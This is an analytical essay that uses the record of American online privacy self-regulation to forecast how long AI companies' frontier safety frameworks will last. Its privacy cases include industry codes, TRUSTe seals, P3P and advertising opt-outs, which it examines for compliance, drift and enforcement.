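# What the record of privacy self-regulation predicts for frontier AI safety frameworks

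## What can old privacy promises tell a forecaster about AI safety frameworks?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model passes stated thresholds. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

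Frontier AI safety frameworks have existed for three years, which is a short time to learn whether companies keep such promises. Forecasters therefore need evidence from elsewhere, and one possible source is American internet privacy. From 1997 onward, websites, data brokers and advertising companies wrote their own privacy rules while officials warned that a law might follow. Some of those promises lasted and some didn't, and enough people checked that a forecaster can count how many did.

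### How a framework works

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if it needs more time to put them in place. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it.

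The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes two thresholds that companies usually set in sequence. A model crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", when it could contribute to extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and assesses whether the model is now safe enough to release or train further. So a model can cross the capability threshold and still be released. A pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready, matters only when the company finds in that second assessment that the model is not safe enough.

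The evaluation group METR compared all twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. The commitments also vary widely in strength. Meta promises to stop development if it assesses that a model has reached its critical threshold and it cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon says its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards". xAI refers to thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", wording that seems hard to violate whatever xAI does.

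Companies write, apply and revise these documents themselves. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had gone through nine versions by July 2026, one of which dropped its pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise" the policy.

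There is a decent case for letting companies revise their safety frameworks. The early thresholds were guesses about technology that nobody had built yet, and a company that discovers a better test shouldn't have to keep running the worse one. But a forecaster then has to predict both whether a company will do what it promised and whether the promise will still be in place.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but in the passages METR quotes, the developer still chooses the thresholds.

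### Why privacy after 1997

The commercial internet was new in 1997 and growing very fast. Advertisers spent $267 million on it in 1996 and $4.6 billion in 1999, according to *Privacy Online* (2000), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Officials worried that a law would be immediately out of date or would stifle the market's growth, and people make much the same argument about AI.

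The FTC observed that no single law recognised a citizen's general right to informational privacy. Congress had passed privacy laws for credit reports, and it added laws for children's websites in 1998 and financial institutions in 1999, but ordinary shops and web portals could still collect whatever data they liked.

The companies did face a threat of regulation. In July 1997 the White House endorsed self-regulation in its policy for electronic commerce, but warned that if industry failed, the administration would face "increasing pressure to play a more direct role". A year later, the trade paper Washington Technology (1998) reported that the president's internet adviser, Ira Magaziner, was saying time might be running out. The law professors Solove and Hartzog (2014) conclude that companies posted privacy policies partly to stave off regulation, and that this worked to a significant extent.

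The threat didn't stay constant, and for forecasting purposes this is one of the better features of the record. Rubinstein, in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, traces the swings:

- In 1998 the FTC's chairman called industry's efforts "inadequate and disappointing" and asked for a law unless they improved by the end of the year.
- In 1999 the agency decided to give self-regulation more time.
- In 2000 it voted 3–2 to recommend a general online privacy law, which Congress did not pass.
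- In 2001 a new chairman shelved the question and turned to spam, identity theft and other concrete harms.
- By 2009 another chairman was warning the advertising industry that Congress and the FTC might regulate after all.

A forecaster can therefore compare what companies did when a law looked close with what they did when it looked remote.

As with privacy, governments began by asking AI companies for promises. Seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and sixteen agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Linda Griffin, a policy executive at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) that companies would very likely break the new promises, because technology companies had spent decades ignoring rules they wrote for themselves. She may be right,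 but she doesn't say how many companies broke how many promises, or over how many years.

The older debate about privacy self-regulation had the same problem. Critics said that the codes covered too few principles and too few companies, that nobody enforced them, and that outsiders couldn't see what was going on. Defenders answered that laws have costs too and that companies that abuse their customers' data will lose customers. Rubinstein found the debate inconclusive and turned to case studies, which seems like the right choice.

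### How the FTC punishes a broken promise

The last resemblance is the kind of regulator that backed the codes. The FTC could not write general privacy rules. Its main tool was Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and in its early privacy cases it relied on the ban on deceptive practices.

A policy statement by the FTC (1983) defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. It presumes that an express claim is material, on the theory that a business wouldn't advertise something its customers didn't care about. It generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration or honest statements of opinion, so a vague promise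 carries less risk than a precise one.

The FTC's first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, shows how the steps connect. GeoCities hosted personal home pages for about two million members and was among the ten most visited sites on the web. The promises and practices below come from the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998).

1. The company makes a public promise. New members filled in a form with optional questions about education, income, marital status, occupation and interests. Beside them GeoCities wrote: "We will not share this information with anyone without your permission".
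2. Its practice differs. The FTC alleged that GeoCities disclosed the optional answers, including children's, to outside companies, which used them to target advertising at members.
3. The FTC issues a complaint. It sets the promise next to the practice and alleges that the promise was false or misleading. It has no need to argue that selling such data is wrong in itself.
4. The company settles. In August 1998 GeoCities agreed to post a clear privacy notice, to get parents' consent before collecting data from children aged 12 and under, and to give members a chance to have their data deleted.

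GeoCities admitted no violation. The FTC had no general power to fine anyone for the original deception. It could seek fines only after it made the settlement final as a consent order, when each breach of the order could bring a fine of $11,000, according to the FTC's announcement.

Customers had even less success enforcing privacy policies themselves. Some sued airlines and websites for breach of contract, but Solove and Hartzog found that they kept losing, mostly because they couldn't show a financial loss or because judges didn't regard a privacy policy as a contract. In practice, that left enforcement to the FTC alone.

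If GeoCities had posted no privacy statement and sold the same data to the same advertisers, the FTC would have had no promise to compare with the practice. The agency told Congress in 2000 that, apart from children's sites, it "lacks authority to require firms to adopt" privacy policies. Silence can count as deception when it makes something else the company said misleading, but under the 1983 statement not all omissions are deceptive. The FTC later made more use of the other half of Section 5, which covers unfair practices and requires no promise. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, which is much harder than showing that a company contradicted its own website.

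This gives companies a reason to promise little, since each promise adds to what they can be held to and a company that promises nothing is nearly safe. In the late 1990s the threat of a law pushed companies the other way, and for a while it was stronger, even though the FTC could enforce every new privacy statement they posted. The FTC's surveys found some kind of privacy disclosure on 14% of sites in 1998 and 88% in 2000, although the later sample came from busier sites, so the true rise was probably smaller.

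But it could enforce them only as written. A company that wanted more freedom with data it had not yet collected could first publish a weaker statement and then act on it.

### Compliance, drift, enforcement and durability

That loophole is the reason to keep four outcomes apart which people tend to run together when they ask whether self-regulation "works".

Compliance is the share of parties bound by a commitment who are found to keep it when someone checks, or the share of its separate promises found to be kept. If nobody checks, compliance is unknown. Drift is the weakening of a commitment over time, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. It can happen because the commitment is rewritten or narrowed, because nobody maintains it, or because members leave. Enforcement is a consequence imposed for breaking a commitment, such as expulsion, an order or a fine. Durability is how long a commitment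 stays in force with its substance intact.

An invented company, Northmoor AI, shows how far these can diverge. In its first year, Northmoor publishes a framework with ten promises. It promises, for example, to have an outside laboratory test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails until safeguards are ready. At the end of the year, an auditor finds that Northmoor has kept all ten promises.

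In the second year Northmoor revises the document. It replaces the outside laboratory with "internal or external experts", and its promise to hold a model back becomes a promise that it "will consider" doing so. The auditor again finds that Northmoor kept all ten promises. In the third year Northmoor deletes three of the other promises as out of date, and the auditor finds that it kept all seven that remain.

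Northmoor has complied fully with its framework every year, but only five of the original ten promises survive as written, and the most important one lasted a single year. There has rightly been no enforcement, because Northmoor never broke a promise. Someone who looked only at the audits would consider the framework a complete success.

Drift also doesn't prove bad faith, because the measure records that a promise got weaker but not why. The three deleted promises may have been out of date. Williams and Freund make a version of this argument about Anthropic's own revision. On balance, they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't follow.

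The opposite pattern also occurs. If the FTC's allegations were right, GeoCities left a strong promise on its form while doing something else, so compliance failed without any drift in the promise. A deception case can address GeoCities' conduct but is of little use against Northmoor's.

### From old cases to a forecast

The standard way to forecast from a record like this is to choose a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. Forecasters calculate how often the outcome occurred in that group, which is the base rate, and then adjust for how the new case differs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 12 of 20 voluntary codes lost their substance within five years. The starting estimate for a new code is then 60%. If most of the surviving codes were backed by law and the new one is too, the forecaster uses judgment to lower the estimate from there,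 perhaps to 45%.

This method depends on choosing cases well. Scandals are better documented than quiet compliance, so a sample of famous failures will make privacy promises look worse than they were. The privacy cases also share a regulator and many of the same companies, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent cases would.

The privacy cases, by starting date:

- 1997: the first codes and privacy seals, from data brokers, websites and advertising networks.
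- 2000: Safe Harbor, under which US companies declared that they met European data-protection principles, and from 2016 its successor, Privacy Shield.
- 2008: the revived codes for advertising that follows people's browsing.
- 2010: Do Not Track, a browser signal asking sites not to track the user, and from 2020 a similar signal with California law behind it.
- 2011: the FTC's orders against Google and Facebook over broken privacy promises.

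## How long did the first privacy codes last?

Between 1997 and 2000, American companies set up five programmes to show that they could protect privacy online without a new law. By 2003, only one was still running largely as promised. Most of the dates below come from *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history of these programmes written for the World Privacy Forum, a public interest research group that Dixon runs.

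| Programme | Began | Ended or faded | Lifespan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | June 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years | Closed, citing a new law |
| Online Privacy Alliance | June 1998 | Late 2001 | 3½ years | Went quiet without closing |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | March 1999 | 2007 | 8 years | Stopped taking applications |
| Network Advertising Initiative (first version) | November 1999 | 2002 or 2003 | 3 years | Fell from 12 members to two |
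| Privacy Leadership Initiative | June 2000 | July 2002 | 2 years | Handed its work to other groups |

The first privacy codes lasted a median of about three and a half years, though this depends on what counts as an end. The Network Advertising Initiative never formally closed, and it revived in 2008, so it would be a survivor if only closures counted as ends.

### What the programmes promised

The Individual Reference Services Group came closest to a detailed code. Its fourteen members, which included LexisNexis and the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and Trans Union, sold information that identifies or locates people. They agreed to limit who could get the non-public information, and to supply other look-up services only if those followed the same rules. Each member also had to undergo a yearly review and publish a summary. In December 1997 the FTC recommended giving the group a chance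 to prove itself, although people still couldn't see the public records that members held on them and so couldn't spot mistakes. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* cites signs that some members were reviewed, but the group never posted the reports on its website, so its compliance rate is unknown.

The Online Privacy Alliance, founded by former FTC commissioner Christine Varney, was broader and looser. More than 80 companies and trade associations had joined by mid-1999. Members promised to post a policy explaining what they collected, who received it and what choices customers had. But the alliance did not monitor or punish them, according to *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), an FTC report to Congress. In 2011 its website still listed about 30 members, at least one of which no longer existed.

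The Privacy Leadership Initiative was barely a code. IBM, Ford, AT&T and others announced a $30–40 million campaign to show consumers how to protect themselves, and said they would develop an "etiquette" for handling personal data. It was probably more a lobbying effort than a case forecasters should count, but excluding it raises the median lifespan only slightly.

The Network Advertising Initiative is the clearest example of a privacy code weakening over time. Its members placed ads across many websites and used cookies, small files stored in the browser, to follow people between them. They promised an opt-out, but it was stored as a cookie, so anyone who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also erased the opt-out. The group started with 12 companies, a fraction of the industry, and soon had two. It then created an associate membership that did not require full compliance, and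 by 2006 associates outnumbered full members. It had delegated enforcement to TRUSTe, a website certification company that was itself a member of the group for a year. TRUSTe reported less and less about complaints and stopped issuing separate reports in 2006. The World Privacy Forum found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits the group's principles required.

### Why the FTC changed its mind

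While these groups were recruiting, the FTC was checking websites for privacy policies. It judged the sites by four principles: notice (telling people what the site collects), choice (letting them refuse further uses), access (letting them see and correct their data) and security. In its 1998 survey, only 2% of sites had a comprehensive policy.

Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, ran the next survey in March 1999 with industry funding. She drew 361 sites from a list of the busiest servers on the web. In *Protecting Privacy Online* she reported that about 67% posted some kind of disclosure. She counted a policy as comprehensive if it had at least one statement on each of the four principles, plus contact details. Thirty-two sites met that standard, which was 14% of those with a disclosure and 9% of the sample.

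The FTC took this as a reason to wait. In July 1999 it told Congress that companies had made real progress on notice, that the seal programmes were too new to judge, and that a law was "not appropriate at this time". Commissioner Sheila Anthony disagreed and wanted baseline legislation. Commissioner Orson Swindle thought the report was too hard on industry because the FTC had spelled out the four principles in detail only a year earlier, which seems a fair complaint.

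In early 2000 the FTC ran its own survey, with a random sample of 335 busy sites and a separate group of 91 from the 100 busiest. Among sites in the random sample that collected personal information, 20% covered all four principles, roughly double Culnan's nearest equivalent figure of 10%. The FTC asked for a law after this increase.

This makes more sense given that the agency was aiming for protection across the whole market. Four-fifths of sites fell short, even under scoring so generous that a site could earn credit for access just by letting visitors update an email address. Only 8% displayed a privacy seal, though the FTC had called enforcement crucial since 1998. Two commissioners who had voted to wait in 1999, Robert Pitofsky and Mozelle Thompson, now joined Anthony in supporting legislation. In his *Dissenting Statement*, Swindle objected to an "unwarranted reversal". A statement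 on the FTC's website also criticized the majority for offering no "analysis of the costs of legislation".

Companies could make a better case for self-regulation from the busiest sites, where the samples are easier to compare. The share of these sites with any privacy disclosure rose from 71% in 1998 to 93% in 1999 and 100% in 2000, and the share covering all four principles rose from 22% in 1999 to 42% in 2000. The threat of a law plausibly got the biggest companies to disclose a good deal more.

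These surveys don't strictly measure compliance, because the surveyors read what sites said about their practices without checking what they did, and most sites had never joined a programme. Sites with a seal are more informative, because TRUSTe and BBBOnline both had rules on all four principles. Of the 27 sealed sites in the FTC's random sample, 52% covered all four, as did 56% of the 41 in the most popular group. Some of the shortfall may reflect old contracts, since TRUSTe tightened its rules in December 1998 and some members were still on earlier terms in mid-1999.

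### Paying for a seal

A privacy seal is a logo that a website can display if it posts a policy that meets the certifier's rules, pays a yearly fee and agrees to a complaints process. TRUSTe, which two non-profits founded in 1997, also planted traceable entries in members' databases to check whether they honoured removal requests. By May 2000 it had licensed more than 1,200 sites, while BBBOnline, part of the Better Business Bureau system, had licensed about 450.

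The certifier earns a fee when it accepts a site and nothing when it turns one away. If it also checks carelessly, dishonest sites have a strong reason to apply because they gain most from looking honest, a problem economists call adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, counts a seal as informative only if a site that has one is more likely to be trustworthy than a site that doesn't.

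Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that didn't come from the certifiers, so he used data from SiteAdvisor, a commercial service. Its software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. On test computers, it also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware. Of about half a million popular sites, 924 had TRUSTe certification. By SiteAdvisor's data, 50 of these (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. BBBOnline did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287, but that is too few to rule out luck. Edelman attributed its record to stricter vetting, including a requirement that applicants belong to a local Better Business Bureau.

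TRUSTe (2006) had already answered an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It added that two of the four offenders Edelman named had left the programme, and that a third had never been certified and was on TRUSTe's list by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that one of the departed companies, Direct Revenue, had kept its certification for at least eight months while distributing advertising software notorious for installing itself without consent.

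TRUSTe's point about SiteAdvisor is partly right. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the 5.4% figure doesn't measure how many sites broke their promises. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But the figure suggests that TRUSTe's rules and checks let in many of the sites that users most wanted to avoid. The membership also seems to have got worse. Judged by their later behaviour, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Enforcement was rare. Edelman cites two revocations in ten years, and 3,416 complaints from 2003 onward that led TRUSTe to require no changes. But TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, and that it had publicly expelled one member, Gratis Internet.

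In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had also broken its own website's promise to recertify every company each year, skipping the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites at the start of 2006, and *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found 3,417 on its list in July 2010. At one review per site per year, TRUSTe owed very roughly 11,000 to 24,000 reviews over the seven years, so the thousand it skipped may have been between 4% and 9% of the total. The rate would be higher if one review covered several sites, but TRUSTe probably still did most of the reviews it had promised. The FTC acted about eight years after the first skipped reviews.

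BBBOnline, the stricter certifier, closed its privacy seal to new applicants in 2007, while its laxer competitor kept growing. Edelman thought BBBOnline closed the seal because so few sites had chosen to take part.

### Promises that only a browser read

Another project, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), tried to do without certifiers. It let a website publish its privacy policy in code, so that a browser could compare the policy with the user's preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, started formal work on P3P in 1997 and published the standard in 2002. Cranor, who helped develop it, recalls in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2013) that the working group closed in 2006 because industry had stopped participating.

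Websites kept using P3P anyway, because Microsoft had built it into Internet Explorer. By default, the browser rejected cookies from outside companies such as advertisers unless they came with an acceptable "compact policy", a string of short codes summarising how the site used cookie data. But Internet Explorer could not check whether the codes were true, and it accepted many meaningless ones.

Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites in August 2010 and found errors in 11,176 of them, about 34%. The sites with errors included 134 certified by TRUSTe and 21 of the 100 most visited. Some mistakes were clearly accidental, such as swapped letters. Others looked more deliberate. Thousands of sites used an identical invalid policy that people had recommended online to get around cookie blocking, and some sent strings such as "AMZN", which has no meaning in P3P. Internet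 Explorer accepted the cookies in 98% of the invalid cases.

The 34% may overstate or understate the problem. Large companies repeated one mistake across many sites, and counting each domain once lowers the rate to 24%. But the software could detect only codes that were malformed, missing or contradictory, so it missed false codes that were well-formed. The standard also required a full policy behind every compact one, and only 21% of the sites had it. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on, yet by 2010 the FTC had not brought a case over a false one.

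### Did the codes fade when the threat did?

Gellman and Dixon think industry built the early programmes quickly while regulators were watching and let them lapse once they stopped. Comparing the dates is a reasonable first test of this claim.

| Date | Political pressure | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | FTC workshop on look-up services | Data brokers announce their group there |
| June 1998 | FTC tells Congress that self-regulation has not taken hold | Online Privacy Alliance issues guidelines; Better Business Bureaus announce BBBOnline's privacy programme |
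| November 1999 | FTC workshop on tracking by advertisers | Network Advertising Initiative announced there |
| May–June 2000 | FTC asks for a law; a senator prepares a bill | Privacy Leadership Initiative starts |
| 2001 | New FTC chairman shelves the request | Data brokers' group closes; Online Privacy Alliance goes quiet |
| 2002–2003 | FTC favours a market-based approach | Privacy Leadership Initiative closes; Network Advertising Initiative has two members |
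| 2007 | FTC schedules a meeting on targeted advertising | Advertising companies start to rejoin; BBBOnline's seal closes to applicants |

All five programmes appeared at an FTC event or within about a month of one. The Privacy Leadership Initiative appeared just after Senator Fritz Hollings responded to the FTC's request with his own privacy bill, which Nextgov covered in *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000). Proposing a code could also delay action by the FTC. In June 2000 the agency held back its recommendations on tracking because it was still discussing the advertisers' proposals with them, according to its *Online Profiling* (2000).

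It is hard to say exactly when the threat faded. It could have been in 2001, when the FTC changed chairman, or in January 2002, when Howard Beales, the FTC's head of consumer protection, gave a speech describing privacy notices as a way for companies to compete. The dot-com crash happened in the same years, so some advertising networks may have left the Network Advertising Initiative because they had gone out of business.

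Industry also gave its own reasons. Ron Plesser, a lawyer for the data brokers' group, said it made no sense to keep the code when the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the 1999 financial privacy law, now regulated the same information. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive, since look-up services are not financial institutions and the law was almost two years old by then. They also cite reports from the time that members had tired of paying for an expensive organisation once they no longer felt threatened. Their legal argument isn't conclusive, because Plesser was talking about the information, and a law can restrict data from a bank or credit bureau without treating every later buyer as a bank. If he was right, the code ended because something stronger had replaced it, and it shouldn't count as a failure. The Privacy Leadership Initiative likewise described its closure as a transfer of its work to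 established business groups.

Gellman and Dixon are also critics who picked their own cases, and they count any programme that disappears as a failure, whatever it achieved first. They left out TRUSTe, the main survivor, saying it had changed too much and needed separate treatment. This omission could make the codes look shorter-lived than they were. But Gellman and Dixon also suspect that some smaller efforts vanished without a trace, and missing those could have the opposite effect.

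BBBOnline and TRUSTe are the main exceptions to the pattern. BBBOnline accepted applicants for its seal for about five years after the others had faded, and TRUSTe outlasted all of them. Both sold a logo that websites believed would win customers, so their income didn't depend on fear of Congress. P3P had support from Internet Explorer instead, and *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues) found that adoption was still growing between 2003 and 2006, when a general privacy law was unlikely. Safe Harbor, which the US Commerce Department ran, was also still operating in 2011. The fading threat of legislation seems to have been most dangerous to programmes that had nothing else to keep members interested. Programmes with other support lasted longer, but they didn't necessarily maintain their standards.

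The best evidence for Gellman and Dixon's argument is that the Network Advertising Initiative became more active when the pressure returned. In 2007, years after the dot-com crash had ended, several companies joined the group or said they would once the FTC had scheduled its meeting on targeted advertising. The following year, the group published new draft principles and asked for public comment, which it had not done with the originals.

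## Did advertising companies follow the codes they revived in 2008?

Advertising companies mostly did what the text of the codes required. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) issued a revised code in 2008, and when researchers checked three years later, most members met most of its requirements. They were slower to adopt a second code, which the wider advertising industry published in 2009. Neither code required an end to tracking, although many people thought opting out would stop it.

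This time companies also joined and stayed. *AdChoices*, a Carnegie Mellon University audit (Komanduri, Shay and colleagues, 2011), counted 34 NAI members in January 2010 and 74 in August 2011. NAI's latest annual report (2026) again gives 74. It also celebrates 25 years of "continuous operation", although the group was down to two members in the early 2000s.

### What members had to do

The NAI's code required each member to explain in a privacy notice what data it collected for targeted advertising, how it used the data and roughly how long it kept it. Each member also had to offer an opt-out, on both its own website and the NAI's, that lasted at least five years. A member needed a person's consent before using sensitive information, such as health data, to target that person.

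The second code came from the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade groups that included the NAI. The DAA published its principles in July 2009, a few months after FTC staff issued their own, and launched its programme in October 2010. One of its members, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, listed "fend off adverse legislation and regulation" as one of its core objectives.

The DAA's main addition was "enhanced notice". Any page where companies collected or used browsing data for targeted advertising had to carry a prominent link to an explanation and an opt-out. The link was usually the AdChoices icon, a small blue triangle in the corner of an ad. Companies also had to state publicly that they followed the DAA's principles.

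The industry's best argument for these codes is that the law offered most Americans nothing similar. NAI's *Network Advertising Initiative Principles & Self-Regulatory Framework* (2024) describes the old code as defining members' duties "in the absence of state or federal consumer privacy laws". That seems fair, and the FTC could also enforce each public promise of an opt-out.

The codes applied only to companies that joined. Most of the largest advertising companies did, but only about 20% of the 2,750 tracking companies known to Ghostery, a marketing technology firm, listed an affiliation with either group.

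### What opting out stopped

Targeted advertising of this kind depends on recognising the same browser on different websites. Suppose a woman reads pram reviews on one website and then opens a newspaper's website, and the same advertising network places ads on both. When she opens the reviews, the network stores a cookie with a unique number in her browser. The browser sends that number back whenever it loads something from the network, so the network can tell that the same browser visited both sites and show her a pram ad beside the news.

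If she opts out, each network stores another cookie to record that it shouldn't choose ads based on her browsing. But under the NAI's code, the network could keep collecting data about her browser for other purposes, "such as ad delivery & reporting". It could still recognise her on both websites, as long as it didn't use what it learned to pick the pram ad. Networks need some data to count the ads they deliver and avoid showing the same one too often, but it isn't obvious that they need a record of everything she read.

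The DAA's principles offered a choice about "the collection and use of data" for behavioural advertising, which appeared to go further. But *Tracking the Trackers* (Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, 2011) reports that a lawyer from the firm advising the DAA confirmed that the difference in wording had no practical effect. Both codes also exempted what a company did on its own websites.

The NAI did not explain its opt-out tool clearly. It told visitors that the tool replaced a network's unique tracking cookie, but also that the tool did not delete or replace the cookies used for serving ads. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quoted this explanation in a blog post and asked, "So does opting out stop tracking or not?" (Stanford CIS, 2009).

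Companies defined opting out differently. Komanduri and colleagues found that in the summer of 2011, 69 of the 74 members gave their own definitions. Of these, 35 said they would stop tracking the user or collect no data, and seven said they would collect less. The remaining 27 promised only to stop targeting ads, and three of them said they would keep collecting data.

### What outsiders found in 2011

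Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student in computer science and law, used software to record how members' cookies changed when a user opted out on the NAI's website. The software found tracking content from 64 of the 75 members, according to the law firm Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out*.

Komanduri and colleagues instead checked members' compliance with the written rules of both codes. They read every member's privacy policy, tried both opt-out websites in three browsers, and looked for notices on four pages of each of the 100 most popular US websites. They did this in February and March 2011 and again that summer. The second round ended just after 29 August, the Interactive Advertising Bureau's deadline for its members to comply with the DAA's rules.

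| Practice | Required by | Result | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe data, its uses, retention and opt-out | Mainly the NAI | 55 of 66 members did in February | Komanduri and colleagues |
| Make opt-out cookies last five years | NAI and DAA | All cookies tested in August did | Komanduri and colleagues |
| State adherence to the DAA's principles | DAA | 2 of 66 members in February, 18 of 74 by September | Komanduri and colleagues |
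| Put a notice on pages with targeted ads | DAA | 35% of pages in spring, 50% in summer | Komanduri and colleagues |
| Stop tracking after an opt-out | Some members' own policies | At least 8 members left tracking cookies | Mayer |
| Remove tracking cookies after an opt-out | Neither code | 33 of 64 members did not | Mayer |

Mayer's 33 companies attracted the most attention, but most had probably broken no promise. *Preliminary Results Reported from Stanford Tracking the Trackers Study*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, pointed out that the NAI's guidelines required members only to honour opt-outs from targeting. At least ten members did more than their policies promised and removed the cookies.

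The eight companies that had promised to stop tracking are a more serious matter, and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asked the FTC to investigate them for deception. If about 35 members were making that promise in July, as they were later that summer, about a quarter of them seem to have broken it. This estimate is very rough. Mayer called his findings preliminary and his software experimental, and a leftover cookie doesn't prove that a company kept using it.

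The notice results are also hard to interpret, because the DAA's rule covered only behavioural ads, those chosen from a person's browsing on other sites, and outsiders couldn't tell which ads those were. Komanduri and colleagues excluded ads that matched the page, such as drug ads on a medical website, and relied on industry statements to assume that about 80% of the ads they encountered were behavioural. If that is right, notices on half the pages fell well short of what the rule required.

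Hernandez and colleagues counted individual ads instead of pages. On the homepages of the 500 most popular US websites in August 2011, they found the AdChoices icon on 62 of 627 ads, or 9.9%. They didn't consider this a test of compliance, because they thought a link in a website's privacy policy might be enough to satisfy the DAA's rule. They also cited industry figures implying that only a very small share of ads were behavioural. If the true share was 10%, an icon on 9.9% of ads could mean almost full compliance. But advertising companies had also claimed that the vast majority of ads were behavioural and that the biggest companies had embraced the icon. With the icon on so few ads, those two claims could hardly both be true.

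The August deadline clearly had some effect. Komanduri and colleagues found that 22 members changed their privacy policies that month, ten of them in the final week. Of the 49 websites with relevant ads in both spring and summer, 20 improved their notices. Many took the easiest route, a single link at the bottom of the page, which appeared on three websites in spring and 17 in summer. Some of the pressure came from advertisers. Almost all of Verizon's ads carried a notice, whichever network delivered them.

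### Why the NAI's own reports looked better

For 2010, the NAI reported that "the vast majority of evaluated member companies met their compliance obligations". This and Mayer's result can both be true, because the NAI and Mayer checked different things. A network that stopped targeting a user but left its tracking cookie in place would satisfy the NAI's code and still be among Mayer's 33. The NAI also evaluated only the 34 companies that were members at the start of 2010, while Mayer tested many newcomers.

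The NAI's report also disclosed opt-outs that had failed, members that had broken the rules on tracking without cookies, and a company that had used health information to target ads without consent. One member withdrew from the group. Any voluntary code has this weakness, since a company can escape a rule by leaving.

Outsiders never properly tested whether companies stopped targeting people who opted out, which was the central promise of both codes. They could see whether a cookie was present and how long it would last, but not how a network had selected an ad. The evidence on whether companies kept this promise therefore comes mainly from the NAI's and DAA's own reviews.

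Neither the NAI nor the DAA punished members often. By early 2012 the NAI had penalised one company, requiring annual independent audits for three years. The Better Business Bureau, which helped run the DAA's accountability programme, published its first decisions in late 2011 against companies with faulty opt-out cookies. The companies repaired the cookies and faced no other penalty.

The programme kept going. In The Markup's *I Tried to Use the Ad Tech Industry's Tool to Opt Out* (2021), the DAA's director, Lou Mastria, counted more than 120 enforcement cases, or about a dozen a year, some of which the programme had referred to regulators. This count can't be used as a rate of punishment, because a case could end with the company fixing the problem, and the DAA's rules applied to websites and advertisers as well as to the networks in its opt-out tool.

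### Could people use the opt-out?

Even an opt-out that works is of little use to people who don't know about it. The market research firm Parks Associates found that 5% of consumers were aware of the AdChoices icon in 2011 and 6% in 2013. Among those who had noticed the icon without clicking it, 59% didn't know it could lead to an opt-out.

The DAA now reports far higher figures. In its *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026), 85% of 1,003 US adults said they recognised the icon at least somewhat. Thirteen more years of exposure to the icon would explain some of the increase. But the question also named the icon and described its blue triangle, which makes it easier to say yes, and people can recognise a logo without knowing what it does.

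People who reached the opt-out pages often misunderstood them. In a survey by McDonald and Cranor, only 11% of participants could correctly say what the NAI's page did, while 34% thought it would stop tracking. In a 2011 laboratory study at Carnegie Mellon, five people tried the DAA's website. One opted out without help, and none understood what opting out meant.

Opt-outs were still stored in cookies, so clearing cookies erased them, as it had under the first code. Four NAI members warned in their privacy policies that some earlier opt-outs might no longer work. An opt-out also covered only the companies that were members at the time. Komanduri and colleagues estimated that someone who had opted out of every member six months earlier would not be opted out of about a dozen companies that had joined since.

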